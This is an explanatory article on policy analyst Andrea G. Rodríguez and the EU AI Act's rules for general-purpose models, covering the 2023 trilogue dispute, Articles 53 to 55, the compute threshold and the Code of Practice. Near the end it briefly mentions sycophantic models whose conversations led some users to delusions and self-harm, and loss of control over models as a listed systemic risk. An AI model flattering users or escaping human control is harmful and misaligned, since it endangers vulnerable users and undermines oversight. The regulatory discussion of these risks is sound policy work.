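# Andrea G. Rodríguez on general-purpose AI and foundation models in EU law

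## Who Andrea G. Rodríguez is, and why foundation models were a problem for the AI Act

Andrea G. Rodríguez is a Spanish analyst of digital policy who worked at the European Policy Centre (EPC), a think tank in Brussels, while the European Union negotiated the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. In the last months of the talks, negotiators had particular trouble deciding whether the law should regulate AI models themselves or only how people use them.

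The dispute was about foundation models, large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The final Act uses its own term, general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. The language models behind ChatGPT fit both descriptions. Rodríguez's job put her close to this debate, but most of her dated talks and papers from those years are about related subjects, mainly digital sovereignty and the security of encryption.

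### Career

Rodríguez studied international relations at the Complutense University of Madrid and then took a joint master's degree in security, intelligence and strategic studies from universities in Glasgow, Dublin and Prague. According to the European Policy Centre's profile *Andrea García Rodríguez*, she joined the centre from CIDOB, the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs, where she was lead researcher of the Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence. CIDOB had started the observatory in July 2021 with the cities of Barcelona, Amsterdam and London, as Fuentealba Diez (2022) reported in *The Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence is presented in Barcelona*. She was also one of 14 young leaders who advised NATO during its NATO 2030 process.

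Rodríguez was Lead Digital Policy Analyst at the EPC by June 2022, and its website still listed her in that role in April 2024. She had left by January 2025, when the EPC published *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe II* with an author note describing her as an associate researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), another Brussels think tank.

Her work since then has centred on quantum technology. CEPS's profile *Andrea G. Rodríguez* lists her as an Associate Research Fellow and as chair of the governing board of ImpaQT, a quantum technology consortium in Delft. She also teaches cybersecurity at the Catholic University of Lille. In 2025 she was one of three rapporteurs of a CEPS task force on moving Europe to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The task force was scheduled to run from April to November, according to CEPS's *Strengthening the EU transition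 to a Quantum Safe World*. CEPS still listed her as a fellow in July 2026.

### Digital sovereignty and quantum security

"Digital sovereignty" can mean a state's authority over what happens online or its independence from foreign technology, and politicians often mean both. The fullest account of Rodríguez's views on it comes from the European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG), a conference in Trieste where she spoke by video link on 21 June 2022. The live captions in EuroDIG's *Digital sovereignty* (2022) are faulty, with gaps where the sound failed, but they preserve the main argument.

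Rodríguez told the panel that European policy in this area had two aims. One was to catch up on the many key issues where Europe had fallen behind; on infrastructure, she mentioned fibre-optic coverage, 4G and 5G. The other was to connect researchers with policymakers and the public sector with the private sector. She thought Europe had so far concentrated on catching up, although this had begun to change in the previous two or three years.

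Rodríguez thought Europe could not do everything alone. She used "autonomy" to mean being able to act independently and rely on one's own resources in key areas, while cooperating with partners where needed. The EU therefore had to decide who its partners were. It had mostly worked with familiar allies such as Canada and the United States, and she also pointed to India, Japan and South Korea.

Rodríguez most strongly criticized China's doctrine of cyber sovereignty, which extends state sovereignty from physical territory to the digital domain. She called this "a very dangerous approach". She asked what role civil society would have, and what safeguards would protect internet freedoms, if every country had a right to full control over what happens online within its borders. She cited Russia's 2019 internet sovereignty law as an example of a government using foreign threats to justify tighter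 control. She also thought Russia's aggression against Ukraine had created an opening for countries that were still looking for a model to follow.

Digital Watch's *Digital sovereignty* (2022), a separate report of the session, also includes a third bridge, between the EU and other significant countries, and reports that Rodríguez called for easing tensions with China and the United States. The transcript clearly contains the call for partnerships, but a call to ease tensions with China is hard to find there.

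The AI Act came up only briefly. The moderator asked whether European policymakers understood the risks of all the new digital rules they were proposing. Rodríguez let others answer first, saying she would like to build on another speaker's answer. Florence G'Sell, a law professor, replied that the Act could burden small companies, but that regulators saw it as a guarantee that might attract customers. The session closed before Rodríguez got another turn, so the warnings about over-regulation in Digital Watch's report came from the other panellists.

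Ten days later, on 1 July 2022, Rodríguez published "Una política digital dual para la UE" ("A dual digital policy for the EU") in *Política Exterior*, a Spanish foreign affairs magazine. The European Policy Centre's list of her activities also includes a session of a House of Lords committee on digital fraud on 6 June and a panel on technology diplomacy that she moderated in Barcelona on 12 July.

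Two short biographies from her EPC years describe a wider field of work. The TRENDS biography, *Andrea G. Rodríguez*, lists cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies, with a focus on the EU and its technology relations with the United States. The IDEES biography, also titled *Andrea G. Rodríguez*, describes research on international and EU policy for emerging technology.

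While the AI Act was under negotiation in 2023, Rodríguez was writing about quantum computers. Her EPC paper *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe* (2023) came out on 17 July, and she gave a talk of the same name (2023) at a cryptography conference on 7 November, during the dispute over foundation models. She addressed the risk that a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. Attackers can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Rodríguez told the conference that it was already too late to prevent these "harvest attacks", though governments could still limit the damage.

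In her 2025 paper, Rodríguez weighed two ways to protect encrypted data from quantum computers. Post-quantum cryptography replaces today's encryption algorithms with ones that should resist a quantum computer, and it runs on ordinary machines. Quantum key distribution uses quantum physics to share encryption keys and needs specialised, expensive hardware. In January 2024, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands had argued for prioritising post-quantum cryptography because they considered key distribution not yet practical in most cases. Rodríguez wanted a roadmap that allowed for both. She proposed that the Commission use the NIS 2 Directive, an existing cybersecurity law, to decide which sectors should switch first, and that public buyers require quantum-safe products. She argued for moving early because Europe had only reacted to security concerns over 5G and could not risk doing so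 again.

This work mentions AI only in passing. The 2023 talk mentions cyberattacks that would use "quantum AI", and the 2025 paper notes that the Commission had placed AI among the four technologies with the most immediate security risks. None of the arguments Rodríguez made at EuroDIG or in the quantum work concerns general-purpose AI models. She wrote neither of the two commentaries on AI regulation that the European Policy Centre lists among its 2023 publications. Her colleague Georg Riekeles wrote the April one alone and the November one with Max von Thun, so they are not evidence of her own views.

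### A law built around intended use

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal treated AI much as EU law treats machinery or toys. A company would have to make sure a product met certain requirements before selling it. The requirements would be more or less demanding depending on what the product was for.

The proposal banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed other uses as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams. Providers of systems for these uses would have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. (Under the Act, a provider is the company or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.) The proposal also required that people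 be told they were dealing with AI when they encountered a chatbot or deepfake. Most other software, such as spam filters, faced no new obligations.

This scheme depends on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 of the proposal defined as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. That works well enough for a program that does one thing, but a foundation model has no single intended purpose, and its developer may not know what customers will do with it.

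Suppose a small firm licenses a language model and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the tool is a high-risk system and the small firm is its provider. The firm now has to show that the training data were relevant and representative, although it did not train the model and may never have seen the data. The developer has the data and could fix a fault once for every product that relies on the model. But the high-risk duties do not apply to the developer, because it never offered the model as a recruitment tool.

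One reason to leave the law that way is that the harm a model can do depends heavily on how it is used. The same model might draft a birthday card or reject a job application, and rules written for hiring would also burden developers whose customers only write cards. A law about uses is also likely to stay relevant longer than a law about one type of technology, which may look quite different in a few years.

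Supporters of regulating models argue that a bias or security flaw in a popular model can spread to every product that depends on it, and that firms further down the chain often cannot see or repair the flaw. Some dangers also come from uses that no provider would declare, such as help with a cyberattack, so a list of intended purposes will not cover them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether firms that build on a model can get enough information and help from its developer through ordinary contracts, or whether the law has to require it.

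### The Council, the Parliament and the trilogue

EU laws of this kind need the agreement of both the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the directly elected European Parliament. Each first settles its own version of the Commission's text. *European approach to AI* (2024) dates the Council's position to December 2022 and the Parliament's to June 2023, and much changed in between.

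Governments had noticed the gap early. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft that mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exclude them. Under that draft, placing one on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. By December 2022 the Council had changed course. Its new position, known as a general approach, extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the likely impact and adapted them in a separate legal act. Providers could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith.

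OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted this position. The Parliament was still working on its own version, and it went considerably further. The text that it adopted on 14 June 2023 contained a new article on foundation models, with duties that applied whatever the model's eventual use and even if the developer gave the model away under an open-source licence. Before release, a provider would have to:

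- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- check its data sources for suitability and possible bias
- test the model for performance, safety and cybersecurity
- write documentation that companies further down the chain could use to meet their own obligations
- register the model in an EU database.

The Parliament also required developers of models that generate text, images or other content to safeguard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties were lighter than the full high-risk regime, but they applied directly to developers and did not depend on a later decision by the Commission.

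The two bodies then had to agree on one text, which the EU usually does through trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Rapporteurs, the members in charge of the file, lead the Parliament's team. For the AI Act, these were Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Tudorache discussed the law with an American audience during the talks, in CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the governments, and in the second half of 2023 that was Spain. The Commission explains its proposal and tries to broker a compromise.

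Officials do much of the work between the meetings, using a table that sets the three versions side by side, with a fourth column for the agreed wording. They settle what they can and leave the politically difficult points to the negotiators. The presidency has to keep returning to the other governments for a mandate, and the rapporteurs need a majority in the Parliament. Any deal is provisional until both institutions have formally approved it, so a few large member states can put it at risk by objecting late.

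Negotiators also had little time. PromethEUs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a joint paper by four southern European think tanks, noted in November that they were aiming for a deal by the end of the year, with elections to the Parliament due in June 2024. Negotiators still had to reconcile the Parliament's direct duties for foundation models with the Council's plan to adapt the high-risk rules later. That same month, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that proposed governing the models through codes of conduct instead.

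## The dispute over foundation models in autumn 2023

In October, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. A few weeks later, the three governments turned against this compromise by proposing codes of conduct.

Rodríguez is not known to have made any public statement on foundation models from October to December 2023. She spoke publicly that autumn about quantum technology, in her conference talk on 7 November and on a European Policy Centre podcast about quantum cyberattacks with Jesse Robbers, a director of Quantum Delta NL, a Dutch quantum technology organisation. The episode discussed a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for investment in several emerging technologies, including AI. The public argument over foundation models came from governments,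 members of the Parliament, AI companies, trade associations and campaign groups.

### From the October compromise to the breakdown

The negotiators left the trilogue on 24 October close to agreeing on tiered rules for foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, write that the Parliament gave up its plan to impose the same duties on every foundation model. The stricter duties would apply to the models with the greatest impact on society, and so mainly to the leading developers, most of them outside Europe.

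Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a draft on 5 November that would require every provider of a foundation model to document the model's capabilities and limits and show that it had complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, arrange audits and assess systemic risks, meaning risks specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU's market or society.

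The Spanish draft also covered general-purpose AI systems, the products that companies build around a model. A provider that licensed such a system to a business for a high-risk use would have had to list the possible high-risk uses and give the business the information it needed to comply with the Act. That would have helped a small firm building a recruitment tool on a licensed model.

Negotiators still disagreed about which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself, because it thought legislators should make such an important decision.

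On 7 November Spain added an enforcement plan. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and it could demand access to a model. For "high-impact" models it would have to use adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

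The compromise collapsed on 10 November, or 9 November according to Kohn and van Neerven. At a meeting of the Council's technical working group on telecommunications, several governments, most importantly France, Germany and Italy, objected to any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

On 15 November, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs, said the negotiators could resolve the dispute by leaving the model rules out of the Act and having a future AI council and later implementing acts settle them. But Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes him as saying, "Delegating is not the desired scenario".

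### What France, Germany and Italy proposed

Italy, France and Germany circulated their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), on Saturday 18 November. The paper opens with support for a comprehensive law on AI systems, then argues that Europe needs rules that foster innovation and competition if it is to lead in AI. The governments wanted the Act to concentrate on general-purpose AI systems and their uses. For the underlying models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act*, 2023).

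The phrase sounds like a contradiction, and journalists interpreted it differently. A Reuters report carried in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described commitments that were voluntary but binding on large and small companies. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* described the commitments as binding only on companies that sign up. DailyAI reported that the plan was stricter than the proposed Act, which is hard to reconcile with how the plan would have worked.

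Developers would have had to write a model card, a document that explains how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation* adds that the contents would follow best practice among developers. Agence Europe also lists intended uses and the results of bias studies among the contents. The code of conduct would follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima AI Process. A European governance body would draw up guidelines and could check how developers applied the model cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and they could follow only after repeated breaches of the code.

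The model card was the firmest part of the plan. It would have given customers and regulators useful information, but a developer could have complied by publishing an accurate card for a badly flawed model. Spain's draft also relied on documentation, but it required risk assessments and audits as well for the most powerful models.

The governments of France, Germany and Italy also opposed tiers. An earlier suggestion was that a code should bind only the major providers, which were mostly American. The Decoder reports that the three governments feared customers might trust a small European provider less, and buy elsewhere, if it did not have to follow the same code as its larger competitors.

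### The arguments over the joint paper

The governments' main argument was that the risk comes from how people apply AI. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe should "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to compete at the top, according to DailyAI. The Commission's original proposal followed the same logic. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, notes that the Commission had expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If that was right, most products built on a foundation model would avoid the strictest duties.

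Technology companies' trade associations took a similar position. In a joint statement of 27 November, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), they complained that the proposals for general-purpose systems and foundation models used diverging and unclear definitions. The three governments objected to writing untested rules into law and offered self-regulation as an interim arrangement. This concern was reasonable because the EU had never regulated foundation models, and its negotiators could not yet agree on how to identify the most powerful ones.

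The other argument was about competition. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, feared that strict rules would put them at a serious disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals. American companies were already far ahead in computing resources, money, data and staff, but the European firms were starting to attract large sums. Aleph Alpha had recently received a funding commitment of $500 million. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the two firms believed regulation would slow them down just as they were catching up.

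In *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel considered it unnecessary to apply every duty in full to every developer, large or small. It warned that doing so might impede innovation and would strengthen companies with a considerable lead, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That is a reason to put lighter duties on smaller developers, as the tiered approach did, but not to exempt OpenAI as well.

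Mistral and Aleph Alpha also had less to lose from the October compromise than their warnings suggest. Its strictest duties would have fallen mainly on their foreign competitors. The two companies would have had to document their own models, but the joint paper would have required model cards from them anyway. The compromise differed more from the joint paper in its copyright duty, the Commission's enforcement powers and the chance that a better model would move the companies into the stricter tier.

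Critics of the joint paper rejected the idea that a model is harmless until somebody applies it. Mozilla Foundation's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* argues that the models themselves carry risks to people's rights and safety. Mozilla had made the same point earlier in 2023 in a brief that more than 60 AI experts and 12 institutions also signed. In *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, the Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, also supported keeping foundation models in the law.

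In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, answered the claim that no other product is regulated at the level of the model. It pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, and argued that this already makes the model a product, even if another company later puts it inside an app. The institute presumed that the three governments wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) also criticizes the three governments' refusal to accept tighter rules.

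The joint paper also did little for firms further down the chain that cannot repair a model's flaws themselves. They might learn of a fault from a model card if the developer had looked for it and reported it honestly, but the card would not oblige the developer to fix it.

Competition also makes voluntary promises hard to keep, because a developer that delays a release for more safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. The joint paper was partly a response to this kind of pressure. Under the proposed code, a developer could have broken its commitments several times before it risked a penalty. The governance body could have checked the developer's model cards in the meantime, but such checks are a weak deterrent when a rival is about to release a better model.

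### The Commission's text and the December deal

Reuters had reported that the agreement between France, Germany and Italy was expected to speed up the negotiations, but a compromise based on tiers now seemed further away to Agence Europe.

The Commission proposed a compromise text on 19 November, the day after the joint paper. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which meant much the same. All providers of these models would have to document them in model cards. Providers of models that posed a systemic risk, initially measured by computing power, would face additional monitoring duties. The Commission would also draw up codes of practice, non-binding guidelines that companies could use to show they complied with the law.

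This gave the three governments model cards and codes but kept the law's two tiers. Kohn and van Neerven considered the text a much softer version of the tiered approach and expected the Parliament to resist. They also noted that the Commission had not mentioned possible sanctions. Negotiators discussed the text on 21 November and did not agree on it, but it seemed to have become the new basis for the talks.

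Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the co-legislators made no more progress at a technical meeting on Monday 27 November. The Spanish Council presidency then adjusted its compromise for a meeting of the member states' ambassadors on 1 December. France, Germany and Italy still did not support its approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The final trilogue was due to start on 6 December.

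All sides had reason to settle. Belgium would take over the Council presidency in January, and the Parliament's elections were approaching. Since the formal steps after a deal take months, Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline at around February. If the negotiators missed it, a new Parliament might have to take up the legislation, and the whole Act could fail over a dispute about one part.

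The last trilogue began on 6 December. Agence Europe reported that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the whole Act, including rules for models, shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks.

Reactions to the agreement were mixed. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, described the Act as a "launchpad" for European start-ups and researchers. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry association, warned that companies and talent might leave Europe. Its head, Daniel Friedlaender, said that "speed seems to have prevailed over quality" and that crucial details were still missing. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) called the agreement extremely important but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open-source software.

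### The four questions that divided the parties

The parties disagreed about whether to regulate foundation models themselves or their uses. The Parliament and the Spanish presidency wanted developers to have duties regardless of what their customers did with the model, while France, Germany and Italy wanted the law to deal with systems and their uses. The December deal kept the rules for high-risk uses and added separate ones for general-purpose models.

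The negotiators also had to decide whether developers' commitments would be binding or voluntary. The Parliament insisted on writing duties into the Act, and the final text included them. The Act also kept the idea of codes from the autumn's proposals, as a voluntary way for companies to show that they were meeting those duties.

The parties were less clearly divided over whether to cover all models or only the strongest. The Parliament's text of June 2023 and the joint paper both treated foundation models as a single category, although the Parliament wanted legal duties and the three governments wanted a code. Spain and the Commission preferred tiers. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains that the final Act has two tiers, with basic duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose systemic risks.

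The negotiators also had to decide who would enforce the rules. Spain had wanted to give the Commission exclusive powers over certain duties, including access to the models. The three governments had proposed a body that could check model cards, but with no sanctions at first. The deal made the Commission responsible for enforcement. Companies had a long time to prepare, because the rules for models became enforceable only in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

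## The final rules and the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2026

The agreement of December 2023 still needed formal approval. The member states' ambassadors considered reopening it but then accepted it, and the Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, according to the International Bar Association. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that models already on the market have until August 2027.

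Rodríguez was still at the EPC when the Parliament voted. She is not known to have commented publicly, then or later, on the Act's two tiers, the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models) or the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. She is also not known to have helped draft the Code. Her CEPS profile mentions advisory and working groups at CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies. These bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act, but the profile does not connect her with that work.

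Her closest known comments on EU AI policy are older. They appear in *Challenges to the governance of quantum technologies in Europe*, an article from her EPC years with sources up to April 2023, where Rodríguez used AI as a warning for the quantum industry. She wrote that experts had long pointed to AI's commercial potential, but the EU lacked urgency and acted late, and none of the world's 30 largest AI companies was European. She wanted the EU to stop treating research and commercialisation as separate matters. She also thought the Coordinated Plan on AI, a 2018 agreement between the Commission and the member states, had achieved some success and could serve as a model for quantum technology. These comments concern investment and coordination, and the article does not discuss what the law should require of a company that develops a general-purpose model.

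### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which models the rules cover. A model counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers) and can generate language or turn text into images or video (Society for Computers and Law, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, 2025).

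Article 53 of the Act gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- write technical documentation about the model, its training and its test results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rightsholders have opted out of data mining
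- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

These duties give limited help to the small firm that builds a recruitment tool on a licensed model. The model's developer now has to tell the firm what type of data it used, where the data came from and how it cleaned them. But the Act's annexes require more in the file for regulators than in the file for customers. Only the regulators' file must describe how the developer looked for biases in the data, which a firm ranking job applicants would most like to know. The firm could argue that it needs this information to meet its own duties, but if the information reveals a fault, Article 53 does not oblige the developer to repair it.

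Some of Rodríguez's colleagues thought these rules could help European business. In *Going beyond the AI Act*, an EPC policy brief of 18 June 2024, Grossi, Torchio and Técourt (2024) expected most European AI systems to run on larger models from companies outside the EU. Putting duties on the developers of those models could therefore move much of the regulatory burden abroad. This argument was almost the reverse of the one France and Germany had made for Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and it suits a continent with many more users of large models than developers. The brief came out of a project that Google supported, although its argument would put more of the burden on companies like Google.

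Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare the two sets of documentation if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if they publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing a model reveals little about the data used to train it. The exception does not cover models that pose a systemic risk.

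### The stricter tier

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models that pose a systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack, since a thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards.

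A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since capabilities are hard to measure, a model is presumed under Article 51 to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total, unless its provider shows otherwise.

Engineers often estimate that total with a simple formula:

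training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the line. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training text needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. Size alone does not settle the matter. The smaller model would cross the line if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would stay below it with 4 trillion. (The formula assumes that every parameter works on every token. Some models use only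 a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those the total is lower.)

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan their computing long in advance, so many will know this before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

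The main objection to this threshold is that it measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. They can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, or let a model reason for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. A dangerous new model could therefore fall below the threshold while an older, weaker one stays above it.

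Defenders of the threshold can reply that regulators need a number they can check before a model reaches the public. Testing capabilities directly is the obvious alternative, but Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* noted uncertainties in benchmarking methods. A compute threshold also spares most small developers, who cannot afford training on this scale. The law does not rely on the threshold alone, either. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can change the threshold, add others, or designate a model below it on grounds such as its number of users or access to tools.

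The reply is a convincing defence of the threshold as a first filter. It is less convincing for the models that most worry the critics, capable ones below the threshold, because their providers have no duty to announce them. The AI Office has to find such models on its own and then gather enough evidence to justify designating them.

### Four versions of the Code

Article 55 does not specify which systemic risks a provider must look for or who should do the testing, so the Code of Practice had to fill in these details. Such codes entered the Act during the trilogues and apparently grew out of the joint paper of November 2023. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had asked for them in its opening position. A provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards are ready. A provider that does not sign must find another way to show the AI Office that it complies.

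IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts wrote the Code in four working groups, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. Copyright and the list of systemic risks were among the most difficult subjects. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, an EPC policy brief by Torchio and Goodger (23 September 2025), follows both subjects through the successive drafts.

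The first draft, from November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

The second draft, published in December, split the list into "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to infrastructure, public security and fundamental rights. Critics said this ranking contradicted the Act, whose definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They also objected that it made addressing serious problems such as large-scale discrimination optional.

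The drafters postponed the third version, planned for mid-February 2025, by at least a month. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the chairs of the working groups wanted to consider the feedback and make the text legally robust, and some industry executives had criticised the draft rules. The third draft kept the split and renamed the lower group "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". Torchio and Goodger write that opponents accused the drafters of putting corporate interests above human rights. The draft also made significant concessions to developers on copyright.

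DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) notes that the process was supposed to end in May 2025. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, only three weeks before the duties took effect. The drafters had dropped the two-level list, protection for whistleblowers, and a requirement for providers to assess whether their own safety measures were adequate.

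Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the ranking but slightly overstated the change when they wrote that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. An appendix still names four risks that every signatory in the stricter tier must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These providers must also examine systematically whether their models create any other risk that is systemic in scale. Torchio and Goodger mention major accidents, child sexual abuse material and harm to mental health as possible examples. They considered the last especially relevant because some users' conversations with sycophantic models had led to delusions and even self-harm.

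Discrimination was on the first list but is not one of the four. A provider must still consider it under fundamental rights, but can conclude that the risk is not systemic in its model. This makes the risk more than optional, though the company still makes the first judgement.

External evaluation survived the negotiations better. The final Code requires independent evaluators, as well as the provider, to test a new model in the stricter tier. The provider can skip the external tests only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Torchio and Goodger thought that the first exception might matter little, because companies want each release to differ from the last. But a model can differ in ways that customers notice and still qualify as "similarly safe", so the exception's effect will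 depend largely on how strictly the AI Office interprets that phrase.

### What a signatory has to do

The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those in the stricter tier. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires, similar to the model cards of the 2023 debate.

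Under the Code's third chapter, a company first writes a general framework that explains how it will judge and control risks. For each new model, it then identifies the possible systemic risks, tests for them and decides whether they are acceptable by criteria it set beforehand. If they are not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It records the results in a model report for the AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary. The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

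Torchio and Goodger considered the timing of the model report the most important flaw. The company only has to send it when it releases the model, so the AI Office might learn of a dangerous new ability too late. They wanted companies to share interim reports before release and the whistleblower protections to be restored. The Act gives the AI Office some warning, since a provider has to announce that a model will cross the compute threshold, but the office still won't know from this what the company's tests have found. A company may also use a model internally for months before it sells access, and during that time employees could be the only people able to raise an alarm.

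They objected that the main copyright measures deal only with web crawling, the automated copying of pages from the internet. Developers also obtain data from connected devices, live data streams and the users of their own platforms. Copyright law still applies to this material, and Article 53 requires a policy that covers it. But a signatory could follow the Code's crawling rules closely and remain vague about data from these other sources.

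Torchio and Goodger also criticised how the Commission ran the process. They cited the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which had found that companies had privileged access to meetings and dedicated workshops. Experts in the working groups had complained that the Commission became less open around the time of the third draft. The US administration had also tried to influence the discussions. Even so, Torchio and Goodger thought the Commission had mostly managed the drafting skilfully, and called the result "an acceptable compromise and first step". They thanked experts from the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for rules on foundation models in 2023, and from the organisation Pour Demain for their contributions. The brief gives its authors' views and does not mention Rodríguez, who had left the EPC by then.

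By contrast, the technology industry association CCIA said in a statement quoted by IPWatchdog that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

### Signatures and enforcement

Most of the large Western developers signed anyway. By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies that had warned against strict rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and in September Torchio and Goodger still counted only one refusal among the largest companies.

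Meta was still bound by the law after refusing to sign the Code, because Articles 53 to 55 apply to every provider. Verfassungsblog suggested that the Code could serve as a regulatory benchmark even if some companies did not sign it. A non-signatory whose testing fell well short of the Code would probably have to explain why its approach was adequate.

Signing the Code brought some practical advantages. The AI Office announced a one-year grace period for signatories that released models after 2 August 2025, and said it would be more lenient with them in future proceedings and fines. The grace period had limited value because the Commission could not fine any provider of a general-purpose model, signatory or not, until 2 August 2026.

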